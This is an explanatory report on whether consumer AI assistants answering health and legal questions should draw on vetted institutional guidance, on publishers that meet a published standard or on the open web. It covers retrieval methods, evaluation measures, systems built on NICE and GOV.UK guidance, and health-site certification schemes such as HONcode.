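# Vetted institutional guidance or the open web as the basis for consumer AI answers on health and law

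## Where an AI assistant's answer comes from

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot answer questions asked in ordinary language, many of them about health or law. A hiker with a rash might ask whether poison ivy is contagious, and a tenant who has moved out might ask how to get a deposit back from a landlord who has stopped replying. Health agencies publish pages on rashes, and governments publish pages on deposits, that would answer most of either question. Whether an assistant uses these pages, other sources, or none depends on how its makers built it.

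The content of the answer can come from three places. One is the model's training. A language model learns by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts text well. Whatever it learned about rashes or deposits is spread across those numbers, so it has no source page to cite. Its knowledge ends when its training does, and it may give the tenant a mix of English and Scottish rules, or of last decade's rules and this year's.

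The assistant can also run a live web search. It sends a query to a search engine, reads some of the results and writes its answer from them. For the tenant's question, the search could return a government page, a law firm's marketing blog or a forum thread by someone with the same landlord.

An assistant can also draw on a collection of documents chosen beforehand, such as the patient pages of a national health service. Each document is a vetted source, meaning that a named body has approved it in advance as reliable. If the assistant is supposed to answer only from the collection, the collection is a closed library. Engineers use the term "grounding" for making an assistant base its answer on supplied documents instead of only on what its model learned in training. Web search and a closed library are both ways to do this.

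### How many people ask

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, found that 34% use a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use one to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor, so they get the chatbot's answer before any clinician's. Use ranges from 44% among adults under 30 to 17% among those 65 and over. In a survey by KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, 29% of adults said they use chatbots for health at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

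Surveys about chatbots probably miss some people who get AI answers without looking for them, because anyone who searches for a symptom may see an AI summary above the results. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots, but six in ten read these search summaries.

The companies' own counts are much larger, partly because they cover more of the world and partly because they define health broadly. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports more than 300 million people a week in July 2026; *Introducing ChatGPT Health* reported 230 million earlier that year. Microsoft handles over 50 million health questions a day across its Bing search engine and Copilot assistant, according to Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah in *Health Check*, who also analyzed more than half a million Copilot conversations from January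 2026. About 40% of the questions were about understanding symptoms, conditions or treatments, and 9% were requests for fitness and lifestyle coaching. One in seven conversations about managing symptoms or a condition was on behalf of someone else, often a child, parent or partner.

There is less data on law. The most direct count comes from *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, for which the British legal think tank JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 16.3% had used a chatbot for help with it. They asked about faulty goods, deposits, evictions and dismissals, and one, the Law Gazette reported, asked "how do I address the magistrates?" Only 6% of these users relied on the chatbot alone, and the average user drew on 3.7 sources of help. Someone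 given a wrong answer therefore has a fair chance of getting a second opinion, although chatbot users were less likely than other people to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%).

American evidence on law is more indirect. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that people without a lawyer brought 16.8% of non-prisoner federal civil cases in fiscal 2025, compared with a long-run average of 11%. The rise was concentrated in case types that rely on formulaic documents. This is consistent with people using AI to draft their paperwork, but the figures don't measure how many did.

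### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

AI assistants usually use the same method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), to answer from the open web or from a chosen collection. Software searches for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model to write from. The passages come from either the pages a search engine has indexed or the documents a closed library's keepers have chosen to include. The steps are otherwise much alike, so one system can serve as an example of many.

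For *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) surveyed 35 published studies for the usual design choices, then built a typical medical system to see where such systems go wrong. Nobody used it for actual care. The researchers tested it with two models that are now old (GPT-4o and the small Llama-3.1-8B) on 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Medical students, residents and clinical fellows graded the results.

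The software first splits the documents into passages, often about a paragraph long, because a paragraph is easier to match to a question than a whole book is. Kim and colleagues' collection held 23.9 million articles from PubMed, the index of biomedical research, and 29.9 million passages from Wikipedia, along with medical textbooks and a clinical reference work. Little more than 1% of the collection, 723,000 passages, came from clinical guidelines by bodies such as the World Health Organization and Britain's NICE. Splitting can also separate a passage from context it needs. For example, the opening line of a page on deposits may state that the page applies only to England, but the passage with the deadline, four paragraphs down, no longer includes that line.

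To index passages for keyword search, the software builds a table that lists the passages containing each word, like the index at the back of a book. For search by meaning, a second, smaller model turns each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. This model is trained to give similar vectors to texts on similar subjects.

**Searching.** A keyword search looks up the words of the question and favors passages that contain the rarer ones. A meaning-based search turns the question into a vector *q* as well and compares it with the vector *p* of every passage. A common score is the cosine of the angle between them,

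similarity(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|),

which approaches 1 as the two vectors come to point the same way. Keywords do well with a drug name or the number of a statute. Meaning does better when the hiker writes "itchy rash from a plant" and the textbook has "allergic contact dermatitis". Many systems use meaning alone or a hybrid of the two, according to Zhao, Miao and colleagues, in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, an August 2026 review of 157 health care studies.

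Either way, the search picks passages that resemble the question, whether or not they help answer it. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Kim and colleagues' system retrieved passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and the smaller model included some of that in its answer. The search may also miss a useful passage because it doesn't look much like the question. For example, a question that describes a patient's symptoms may need a passage on what distinguishes two diseases.

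**Ranking.** The software sorts the passages by score and keeps the top few, 16 in this case. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question together with each shortlisted passage and then sorts the passages again. Kim and colleagues also built an improved version with two other additions. A filter checked up to 256 candidate passages and removed those it classified as irrelevant, even if none remained. The model also drafted an answer before searching, so that the software could search with the draft instead of the question alone. This helps when the draft is broadly correct, but in one child's case the draft named the wrong infection, and the software searched for evidence about that infection.

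The software adds the selected passages to the model's input, along with the question and some instructions, and the model writes the answer. Even when the passages all come from a closed library, the model can still draw on what it learned in training. It may follow the instruction "Use only these passages" most of the time and then fill a gap from memory, so anyone who wants a guarantee that the answer relies only on the library has to check it afterward.

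**Citing.** The model marks which passage supports each sentence. It generates these citations the same way it generates the rest of the answer, so they can be wrong. In Kim and colleagues' test, some references matched no passage that the search had returned. The researchers looked up a sample of these by hand and could not confirm the existence of 13% of GPT-4o's or 77% of the smaller model's. In one answer, GPT-4o gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a real study. That study had used 400 mg to learn how the body processes the drug and did not address which dose is safe.

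### What the measures count

Suppose a good answer to the tenant needs ten facts, including how long the landlord has to return the money, who hears disputes, and what evidence to send. The search returns 16 passages, of which four contain at least one of the ten facts. Retrieval precision is the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, here 4/16, or 25%. Together, the four passages contain four of the ten facts, so coverage is 4/10, or 40%. The two counts need not match, because one passage can contain several facts and two passages can repeat the same one. Kim and colleagues measured 21.8% precision and 40.7% coverage on questions that needed nearly ten facts each on average. They also counted misses, the questions for which no retrieved passage was relevant.

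Fetching more passages tends to raise coverage and lower precision. If the system fetches 32 passages instead of 16, and two of the extra passages are relevant and add one new fact, coverage rises to 50% and precision falls to 6/32, or about 19%. The model then has more useful information, but also more irrelevant text that could lead it into errors.

Coverage can also describe the library itself, as the share of needed facts its documents contain or the share of questions they fully cover. Comparing this with the coverage of the retrieved passages helps show how to fix a bad answer. If the library holds seven of the tenant's ten facts, a better search could raise the passages' coverage from 40% to at most 70%. The other three facts require new documents.

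In this example, the model writes its answer from the original 16 passages and makes eight claims. Four are the needed facts that the passages contain. Two are needed facts missing from the passages, which the model supplied correctly from its training. One is a true but unnecessary detail from a passage. The last is wrong because of staleness. It gives a deadline copied accurately from a passage that was correct when written, but a new law has since changed the deadline.

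Three measures apply to the answer. Faithfulness is the share of its claims that the source passages support. Factuality is the share of its claims that are true. Completeness is the share of needed facts that it includes. The table compares the answer as written with a stricter version, from which the assistant has removed every claim the passages do not support.

| Measure | Answer with two facts from training | Answer held to the passages |
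|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 6 of 8 claims (75%) | 6 of 6 claims (100%) |
| Factuality | 7 of 8 claims (88%) | 5 of 6 claims (83%) |
| Completeness | 6 of 10 facts (60%) | 4 of 10 facts (40%) |

The strict answer is completely faithful to its sources, but it is slightly less accurate and much less complete. The stale deadline is wrong but matches the cited page, so a tenant who checks the citation will find the same deadline there and be reassured. The two facts from training are true, but the tenant would find no source for them. An answer can even be faithful to a correct page and still mislead, if the page sets out English law and the tenant lives in Scotland.

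This example should be read with caution because it assumes that the model's own two additions were right. If both had been wrong, the looser answer would have scored 5 of 8 on factuality, or 63%, and the strict one would have scored clearly higher. Much of the disagreement about vetted sources is about which case is more common, which depends on how good the model and the library are.

It is also harder to grade whether a statement is true than whether a source supports it. When a second grader repeated part of the work in Kim and colleagues' study, agreement on whether a passage supported a given fact was 0.757, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement on whether a statement was factual was only 0.512, even though the graders judging this had more medical training. This is a reason to measure faithfulness, but only 41 of the 157 studies that Zhao and colleagues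 reviewed evaluated grounding or faithfulness, and 47 tested the search separately from the answer. A study that does neither can show that a system gave a bad answer, but can't easily show whether the library, the search or the model was at fault.

An assistant abstains when it declines to answer, usually because the search found no adequate source. Judging abstention requires counting two kinds of error. Suppose people ask 100 questions and the library has no adequate source for 30 of them. The assistant declines 40 times, on 27 of those 30 and on 13 of the other 70. It has answered three questions without an adequate source and declined 13 that it could have answered. A tester who scores only the 60 answers will miss the 13 unnecessary refusals. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that found the opposite error, in which models with too little context often gave a wrong answer instead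 of declining.

### Four positions

The debate over these assistants is about which documents should reach the model and who should choose them. There are four positions. An assistant could answer only from official guidance, such as the pages of a health service or government department, and decline questions that guidance does not cover. It could use sources from any publisher that meet a published standard of trustworthiness, which amounts to an endorsement scheme. The company behind it could license material from named institutions as content partners. Or the company could give a strong general model access to the open web and focus on testing the answers, on the view that whether an answer is correct matters more than the standing of its source. Products tend to mix these approaches. Copilot's health answers, according to Tolmachev and colleagues, rest on thousands of sources identified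 using principles published by the US National Academy of Medicine, and Microsoft adds answer cards made with partners such as Harvard Health.

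## The case for answering only from official guidance

Supporters of restricting assistants to official guidance care first about who wrote the documents. When Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes a guideline, a committee reviews the research on a condition, consults on a draft and publishes its recommendations with the reasons for them. NICE is accountable for the guideline and can correct it. Someone who writes a forum post about the same condition may well be right but has no such accountability, and an assistant searching the open web has only rough ways to tell the two kinds of source apart.

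A closed library also makes answers easier to check. Each sentence should lead back to a passage in an approved document, so readers and the institution's staff can compare the two. If the passage is wrong, NICE can correct it once and later answers will draw on the new text, without anyone retraining the model.

The assistant's makers can also tell it to abstain unless a passage supports its answer. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) adopts a slightly softer rule for the British government's chatbot, preferring a partial answer that admits the gap, or no answer, to a misleading one when guidance doesn't fully cover a question. Supporters think this is the right trade-off in health and law because people who get no answer can still ring a pharmacist or an advice line, which they have no reason to do after a confident wrong answer.

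### Building an assistant on NICE guidelines

*Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind from end to end. The system is designed for clinicians, who rarely have time to search guidelines that can run to more than a hundred pages. It is a research prototype, and nobody has used it to treat patients.

The researchers downloaded 2,164 NICE documents in July 2025 and kept the 300 main guidelines, which average 9,611 words each. Their software split each guideline at its main headings. It split sections longer than 600 tokens (words or parts of words) again at a subheading or paragraph break, repeating 50 tokens on both sides of the cut to keep some context. It merged sections of under 200 tokens with their neighbors. This produced 10,195 passages, most about one topic.

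The system then searches these passages in two ways. The keyword search, a standard method called BM25, gives each word in the question a weight that depends on how rare it is:

weight = ln((*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5) + 1),

where *N* is the number of passages and *n* is the number that contain the word. In a library of this size, a drug name that appears in five passages would have a weight of about 7.5, and a common word that appears in 5,000 would have a weight of about 0.7. A passage scores higher if it uses the rare words often, with an adjustment for its length.

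The second search uses vectors to compare meanings. The researchers illustrate it with a question about whether to consider a clot-dissolving treatment for a patient who has had symptoms of a deep vein clot for a month. The right recommendation scores 0.95 for similarity, and a passage about hormone replacement therapy scores 0.15. But the recommendation covers only patients whose symptoms have lasted less than 14 days, so it doesn't apply to this patient. A high score means that the search has found the right passage, but the model still has to check whether the patient meets its conditions.

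To combine the two searches, the software adds up a score for each passage from its place in the two rankings:

score = *w*₁/(*k* + rank₁) + *w*₂/(*k* + rank₂).

The *w*s set how much each search counts, and *k* limits the advantage of coming first. Suppose both weights are 1 and *k* is 60. A passage that comes first in one search and twelfth in the other scores 0.0303, while one that comes third in both searches scores 0.0317, so it ranks higher. A reranker then reorders the top 15 passages, and the best ten go to the model.

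The instructions require the model to use only the supplied passages, reproduce any relevant tables intact, and never invent a web address. If nothing in the passages is relevant, the model must reply, "No relevant NICE guidelines were found." A question costs about 1.5 cents with what the researchers call the highest-performance combination of models, and an answer takes five to ten seconds on average.

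### What the NICE tests found

Lewis and colleagues tested the search by having a small model write a question from each passage, then checking whether the search could find that passage again. Over 7,901 questions, the keyword search alone ranked the right passage first 48% of the time, the meaning-based search 72%, and the combined search with the reranker 81%. The combined search with the reranker placed the right passage in the top ten 99.1% of the time.

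To test the answers, the researchers prepared 70 questions, such as which factors put a newborn at higher risk of serious jaundice, with reference answers taken from the guidelines. Another language model graded each response for faithfulness. The models date from 2025 and are well behind today's.

| Model | Faithfulness without retrieval | Faithfulness with the NICE library |
|---|---|---|
| O4-Mini | 34.8% | 99.5% |
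| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.9% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 56.6% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 55.0% | 98.3% |

With the library, the smallest model scored within about a point of the largest, so repeating guidance faithfully doesn't seem to need a very capable model. Training on medical text was a poor substitute for retrieval. Meditron3-8B, a small model trained on medical sources, including clinical guidelines, scored 43% without the library.

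An unfaithful claim can still be true, so O4-Mini's 34.8% in the middle column does not mean that about two-thirds of what it wrote was wrong. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 an ordinary web search confined to NICE's website, its score rose from 58.9% to 88.3%. The carefully built index added about 11 points more, so most of the gain came from sending the model to NICE's website.

Seven NHS clinicians then graded two versions of the system, one running GPT-4.1 and the other O4-Mini, on their answers to the same 70 questions. They gave one point for a complete answer and half a point for a partial one. GPT-4.1 averaged 98.7% and O4-Mini 96.6%, and the clinicians considered none of the answers simply wrong. They also marked answers as safe or unsafe, and on average each clinician found 1.0 unsafe answers from GPT-4.1 and 3.0 from O4-Mini.

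The paper reports a 67% fall in unsafe answers. Both versions used retrieval, so the figure compares two models inside the same system. It can't show that retrieval makes answers safer, because the clinicians never graded a model without it.

The unsafe answers mostly left out something important, such as part of the criteria for cancer screening. Faithfulness scores don't measure omissions, and O4-Mini had the highest faithfulness score in the study but three times as many unsafe answers as GPT-4.1. One way to guard against both invention and omission is to show the guideline's own words instead of having a model write an answer. Lewis and colleagues describe an earlier chatbot for University College London Hospitals that works this way. It retrieved all the critical information in its test, but its library was only six small documents.

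### Recommendations, tables and definitions

The layout of a guideline can change its meaning. NICE's thyroid guideline recommends two blood tests for two bulleted groups, certain adults and children. A line below the list adds a third test for both groups if one of the results is low. The model grading the NICE system read that line as applying only to children, so it marked down a correct answer.

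Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) try to preserve this kind of structure in ClinicBot, a chatbot for clinicians that draws on one document, the American Diabetes Association's 2025 standards of care. They sorted the text into different kinds of unit, labeled each with its section and page, and checked them by hand against the original.

The software needs to handle the units differently because they serve different purposes. A recommendation states what the clinician should do and has an identifier and a grade for the strength of its evidence. A table holds thresholds that mean nothing without their row and column headings, so the software has to keep it whole. A definition specifies what a term such as "impaired fasting glucose" covers, and a recommendation that uses the term depends on it. The rest is explanation, which often resembles a question more closely than the other units do. If a patient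 mentions a family history of diabetes and a lack of exercise, a paragraph about risk factors will match those words better than a short recommendation about which test to order. A search that ranks only by similarity could fill the model's input with background and leave out the recommendation.

ClinicBot ranks material by clinical weight. A model first picks the section of the standards that fits the question. The software then collects its contents in a fixed order, with recommendations first, tables second, and definitions and explanation last. The first step is the weak point, because choosing the wrong section would exclude the right recommendation.

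Before the clinician sees ClinicBot's answer, another model checks that every claim cites a recommendation or a table row, and that every threshold matches the source character for character. If the section does not contain enough evidence, ClinicBot replies, "Insufficient guideline evidence for this question." ClinicBot thus enforces the rule that it answers only when a passage supports the answer, whereas the NICE system relies on the model to follow its instructions.

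Even so, the paper's worked example contains a mistake. A clinician asks about a 45-year-old man with a fasting glucose of 130 mg/dL. ClinicBot replies that this indicates prediabetes, and cites a recommendation that gives the range as 100 to 125. But 130 is above that range and above the association's diabetes threshold of 126. The check on numbers would not catch this, because the range is copied exactly and the error is in comparing it with the patient's result. A clinician who opens the supporting evidence has a good chance of spotting the error, which is an argument for traceable answers, but a patient might miss it.

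Nananukul and Kejriwal tested ClinicBot on 30 questions about diabetes. Of its answers, 19 were fully correct, 10 were broadly correct but incomplete, and one was wrong. The paper reports 96% accuracy by counting the incomplete answers as correct. The researchers did not test a version that ranked passages by similarity, so the case for ranking by clinical weight still rests mostly on reasoning about how guidelines work.

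### Questions written from the library

The NICE results look less impressive because the researchers took the questions from the guidelines. The library was therefore bound to contain every answer, and each question needed only one guideline. The questions for the search test probably also shared much of their vocabulary with the passages, because a model had generated them from those passages. The NICE system retrieved everything needed for its 70 questions, while Kim and colleagues' system, which was tested on patients' and exam-style questions, retrieved only about 40% of the facts needed. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They also did not test whether the system would follow its instruction to decline questions that NICE does not cover.

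Defenders of closed libraries can reply that a test like this is meant only to check whether the system can find and repeat an answer that the library contains. A system that failed would be useless however good its documents were. Using questions with known answers also let the researchers distinguish a failed search from a gap in the library. Official text also largely settles some questions. A new drug often needs an appraisal from NICE before the NHS can adopt it, so a patient who asks whether the NHS provides the drug is in effect asking what NICE decided.

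The reply holds for how the system works, but it doesn't show how many of the public's questions the library can answer. Testing that requires questions from outside the library. ClinicBot was tested on 30 questions from a public dataset and a diabetes web forum, and 63% of its responses were fully correct when judged against experts' answers. The clinicians rated about 98% of GPT-4.1's answers from the NICE library complete. The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the questions, but ClinicBot's lower figure is consistent with the objection. A much larger set of outside questions comes from a chatbot that the public already uses.

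### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat uses the roughly 80,000 pages of guidance on the British government's website to answer questions about tax, benefits, visas and other government business. It runs on Anthropic's Claude models. The software filters out unsuitable pages, splits the rest by heading and searches them by meaning. It then adjusts the ranking of the results by document type, using weights that data scientists drew up with content specialists after reviewing every type on the site. ClinicBot's approach is similar, but it works on the parts of one guideline instead of whole documents.

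Before searching, GOV.UK Chat uses a model to sort each message into a category, such as a greeting, a request for advice (which it does not give) or a question that guidance might answer. Separate checks block inappropriate questions and screen the answers.

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two pilots with members of the public. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the government's phone app. Subject experts and automated tools judged accuracy, which rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. The test is fairly strict, since an answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published government content, and many of the failures dealt with only part of a question. The chatbot answered 88% of in-scope questions after the team let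 it ask for clarification of ambiguous ones. If the 90% applies to the questions it answered, about 79 in every 100 in-scope questions got an accurate answer.

That is well below the NICE system's 98.7%, but it probably better reflects how a closed library performs with the public. The Government Digital Service says GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. This would be direct evidence for the closed library, but the post doesn't name the assistants or give their scores. The assessors also judged answers against GOV.UK content, which may have favored GOV.UK Chat because it uses only that content.

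The government released the chatbot quietly in March 2026 and formally launched it in May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reported that the app had 563,000 registered users that month, and they have to opt in to use the chatbot. In August, the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the chatbot experimental.

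Outside testers have been less impressed. In May, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes free tax guidance, asked the chatbot a series of common tax questions. In *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), LITRG praised its answer about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. But when the testers asked about giving a house to a sister, the chatbot told them no capital gains tax would be due. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could face a bill. Asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay the winter fuel payment, the chatbot began its answer with "No". That is right only if the person's total income stays under £35,000, a condition the chatbot mentioned later in its answer. LITRG's results suggested an accuracy below 90%, though from a much smaller sample and on tax alone. The tax expert Dan Neidle also found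 misleading answers on capital gains tax and childcare, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026), which cites a report in The Times.

These mistakes resemble those of the clinical systems. The NICE system left out screening criteria, ClinicBot misapplied a range, and GOV.UK Chat missed the rule on gifts. A closed library keeps out bad sources, but the model can still omit a condition or an exception that a good source states. Checking that a passage supports the answer will protect people only if the check also covers what the answer leaves out. GOV.UK Chat links every answer to its source and tells users to check, which helps those who follow the link, but LITRG worries about people who stop reading after the first line.

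### Plans for an NHS assistant

The NHS has not yet launched an equivalent for health questions. Its new AI tool in the NHS App triages patients by asking about their symptoms, then directing them to a pharmacy, a family doctor or another service, or passing the details to a clinician. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* reports that phone queues fell by 29% at the Sussex practice that tried it. The NHS plans to offer the tool to more than 200,000 patients within a year of the July 2026 announcement, and to all app users by April 2028.

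The government has promised an AI tool that would draw on a more restricted set of sources. Digital Health's *AI tool will launch on NHS App to help tackle health inequalities* describes My Companion, which would give patients "direct access to trusted health information" and help them put questions to clinicians. In *The NHS App, from digital front door to lifelong companion* (May 2026), Liz Clow and Rachel Hope of NHS England use an early prototype and an imaginary patient to show how the future app might work. Patients would ask health questions and get answers based on NHS advice and their own medical records, according to Policy Connect.

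The United States already has a government chatbot that takes health questions, America.gov. The physician Céline Gounder asked it 37 health questions for *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* and found both right and wrong answers. In Britain, the Department of Health and Social Care has finished early research on an AI coach for people trying to change their habits, which it describes in *Exploring the potential of an AI Health Coach* (2025). No test results comparable to GOV.UK Chat's have been published for the coach or for My Companion.

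## The case for admitting any source that meets a published standard

Official guidance leaves out many careful publishers. The Multiple System Atrophy Trust, for example, is a small British charity that writes for people with one rare neurological disease, and a patient may well learn more from it than from general guidance. Supporters of a published standard would let an assistant use the trust's pages if the trust cites its evidence, dates its pages, discloses its funders and corrects its mistakes. On this view, any publisher that meets the standard can be approved, and even a famous institution should lose its approval if it stops meeting it.

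### The National Academy of Medicine's principles

Microsoft and YouTube rely on principles that Kington, Arnesen, Chou and colleagues set out in *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media* (2021). The National Academy of Medicine, a private American nonprofit that advises on health, convened the six authors after YouTube asked for a definition of "authoritative" sources, according to the academy's *Discussion Paper Offers Guidance on Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information*.

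YouTube also gave the academy $100,000 toward the cost. The authors took no payment, and YouTube's staff attended only the first hour of the first of four meetings. The paper discloses that the head of YouTube's health partnerships, the department that sponsored the work, was a member of the academy, and that Google's chief health officer sat on the academy's governing council. The paper gives its authors' opinions and is not an official recommendation of the academy.

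The first principle is that a source should be science-based, meaning consistent with the best evidence available at the time. It should also be objective, which requires steps to limit the influence of money and other interests. Finally, it should be transparent and accountable about its limitations, conflicts and errors. These principles are divided into 19 attributes, which the Council of Medical Specialty Societies' draft sequel of the same title (2022) reprints. Eight concern science (such as citations, peer review and a date on each page), four concern objectivity (such as independence from funders and no advertisements beside health information), and seven concern transparency (such as public corrections and a way to send feedback).

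A credible source should show "a preponderance" of these attributes. Public commenters on the project wanted a simple rating, but Kington and colleagues refused to set a numerical threshold because the attributes are not equally important.

The 2021 principles cover only government bodies and nonprofits in the United States. Checking each of these individually looked infeasible, so Kington and colleagues proposed that platforms could presume, at least initially, that government agencies, accredited hospitals and universities, and journals in the MEDLINE index are credible. This brings back some of the reliance on institutional status that the standard was supposed to replace. Kington and colleagues acknowledge that accreditation measures how well an organization teaches or treats patients, not how well it informs the public.

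The sequel by Burstin, Curry, Ranney and colleagues (2023), also funded by YouTube, covers companies, individuals and foreign organizations, which the first paper did not, as well as nonprofits that have no accreditation. It adds a fourth principle, that sources should be inclusive and equitable. Burstin and colleagues were wary of assuming that charities are impartial, because many depend on one or two funders and much of what they publish helps them raise money. Both papers are about health. A version for law would need other tests, such as whether a page names the jurisdiction it covers.

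### How YouTube and Copilot apply them

YouTube shows a shelf of videos from approved channels when someone searches for certain health conditions. It also shows a panel under some videos describing who made them. It introduced these panels in the United States in 2021 for institutions such as hospitals. The next year it let licensed professionals apply, as Olsen reported in *YouTube expands credible health information labels to providers*.

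Under YouTube's current rules, accredited hospitals, academic medical institutions, public health departments and government bodies in 11 countries qualify without applying. Applicants need a licensed professional, such as a doctor, nurse or psychologist, who attests to following principles for sharing health information. An outside company, LegitScript, coordinates the license check. YouTube excludes channels run by drug companies, health insurers and makers of medical devices.

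An applicant's channel also needs more than 1,500 hours of public viewing in the past year, or 1.5 million views of its short videos in 90 days. This measures popularity, which is not one of the 19 attributes. Kington and colleagues warned that people spreading misinformation can easily manipulate it. A new channel about a rare disease could fail on this rule alone. Burstin and colleagues thought attestation was not enough by itself. YouTube's rules add a license check and a review of the channel, but they don't explain how reviewers decide whether an applicant cites good evidence or is independent of its funders. They also don't list the approved channels or explain the order of videos on the shelf.

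Microsoft discloses less about Copilot. *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) says that Microsoft is "elevating information from credible health organizations across 50 countries" and that its clinical team verifies these organizations using NAM's principles. Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* similarly says that the product "prioritizes referencing" them.

These words suggest that approved sources get a ranking advantage and that other sources can still appear. Suppose a search scores a passage from an unapproved blog at 0.86 and one from an approved hospital at 0.80. A strict filter would discard the blog passage. A bonus of 0.10 for approved sources would put the hospital first, at 0.90, but the blog passage could still reach the model in second place. With a bonus of 0.05, the blog would stay first. The size of the bonus matters about as much as the list of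 approved sources, and Microsoft's descriptions of Copilot Health include neither.

They also leave out how the clinical team weighs the attributes and whether a publisher can apply or appeal. The 2021 principles cover only American organizations, so a team working across 50 countries must have used the 2023 sequel or extended the principles itself. Microsoft has been more open about research papers. Its *Learn More About How Scientific Research is used to Answer Your Health Queries* has a section on how Bing selects and ranks them.

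### The rise and end of HONcode

Certificates for health websites are much older than AI assistants. The Health On the Net Foundation (HON), a Geneva nonprofit established in 1995, wrote a code of conduct called HONcode and awarded a seal to websites that followed it. *A Cross‐Sectional Study of the Quality of Online Information on Periodontal Surgery* lists the code's eight criteria. A site had to give its authors' credentials, support, not replace, the relationship between patient and doctor, protect users' privacy, and cite and date its information. It also had to give evidence for claimed benefits, provide contact details, name its funders, and keep advertising distinct from information.

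*Assessment of the quality of patient-oriented information over internet on testicular cancer* reports that more than 7,000 websites in 102 countries used the code at one point. That was still a small part of the web. *Misinformation of COVID-19 on the Internet* examined 110 websites about the new disease and found the seal on two.

In 2022 the Health On the Net Foundation posted a notice that it would close permanently on December 15. *Health On the Net Foundation 'permanently discontinued'* (Cherian, 2023), a post to the online health forum HIFA, quotes the notice's explanation, "Despite all our efforts, it is no longer possible to maintain it." The notice gave no further reason, and in 2025 a forum member was still wondering why the foundation had closed. The Australasian Menopause Society, which had held the foundation's certificate for 17 years, offers its last certificate for download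 and pledges to keep following the principles (AMS, *HON Affiliation*), but the foundation can no longer check that it does. Software that treated the seal as proof of quality would now be relying on certificates that nobody renews or withdraws.

### Were certified sites more accurate?

Ling, de Pieri and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy, Credibility, and Readability of Statin-Related Websites*, tested fairly directly whether websites that meet a published standard give better information. They scored the top 20 consumer websites from Google searches about statins, the cholesterol drugs, against 20 statements based mainly on medical guidelines. A site got two points for covering a statement completely and one for covering it partly, for a maximum of 40. The eight sites with the HONcode seal averaged 16 and the 12 without it averaged 13.25, a difference too small to be statistically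 significant in a sample of this size. Wikipedia, which had no seal, scored highest with 23.

No site contradicted any of the statements. The scores therefore measure how much the sites left out, and they can't show whether certification prevents false claims. With only 20 sites, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

Other studies compared certified and uncertified sites using two general checklists. The JAMA benchmarks, named after the medical journal, cover basic disclosures such as authorship, sources and dates. DISCERN is a questionnaire for judging the quality of information on treatments, including whether a text explains their risks and benefits.

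*Readability and Quality of Online Information on Osteoarthritis* covered 37 sites, 16 of them certified, and found that the certified sites scored higher on both the JAMA and DISCERN checklists. *Transjugular intrahepatic portosystemic shunt (TIPS) procedure* found the same among 81 sites about a liver procedure. *The Value of Web-Based Patient Education Materials on Transarterial Chemoembolization*, which looked at sites about a liver cancer treatment, found that certified sites had better JAMA scores but no significant difference on DISCERN or in how well they covered the treatment itself.

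The better JAMA scores are close to circular, because a site had to disclose its authors, sources and dates to get the seal. Neither checklist tests whether each statement is true. The statin and liver cancer studies did score medical content, and certified sites had no significant advantage in either. The evidence supports using a certificate to find publishers who disclose who they are and where their information comes from, but it gives little reason to expect their pages to be more accurate or complete.

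The osteoarthritis study also shows that for-profit organizations are more likely than nonprofits or professional societies to apply for a voluntary seal. In its sample, 80% of for-profit sites had the seal, compared with 21% of nonprofit sites and none of the professional societies' sites. An assistant that admitted only certified sites would have excluded every professional society in the sample.

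### The PIF TICK

The main British mark is the PIF TICK. The Patient Information Forum (PIF), a membership body for producers of health information, launched it in May 2020. It developed the mark after NHS England announced the end of its own Information Standard, according to pharmaphorum's *Creating health information that truly meets patient needs*. By 2023 it had more than 90 accredited members (Wills, *PIF TICK Awareness and Healthcare Professional Toolkit*, 2023).

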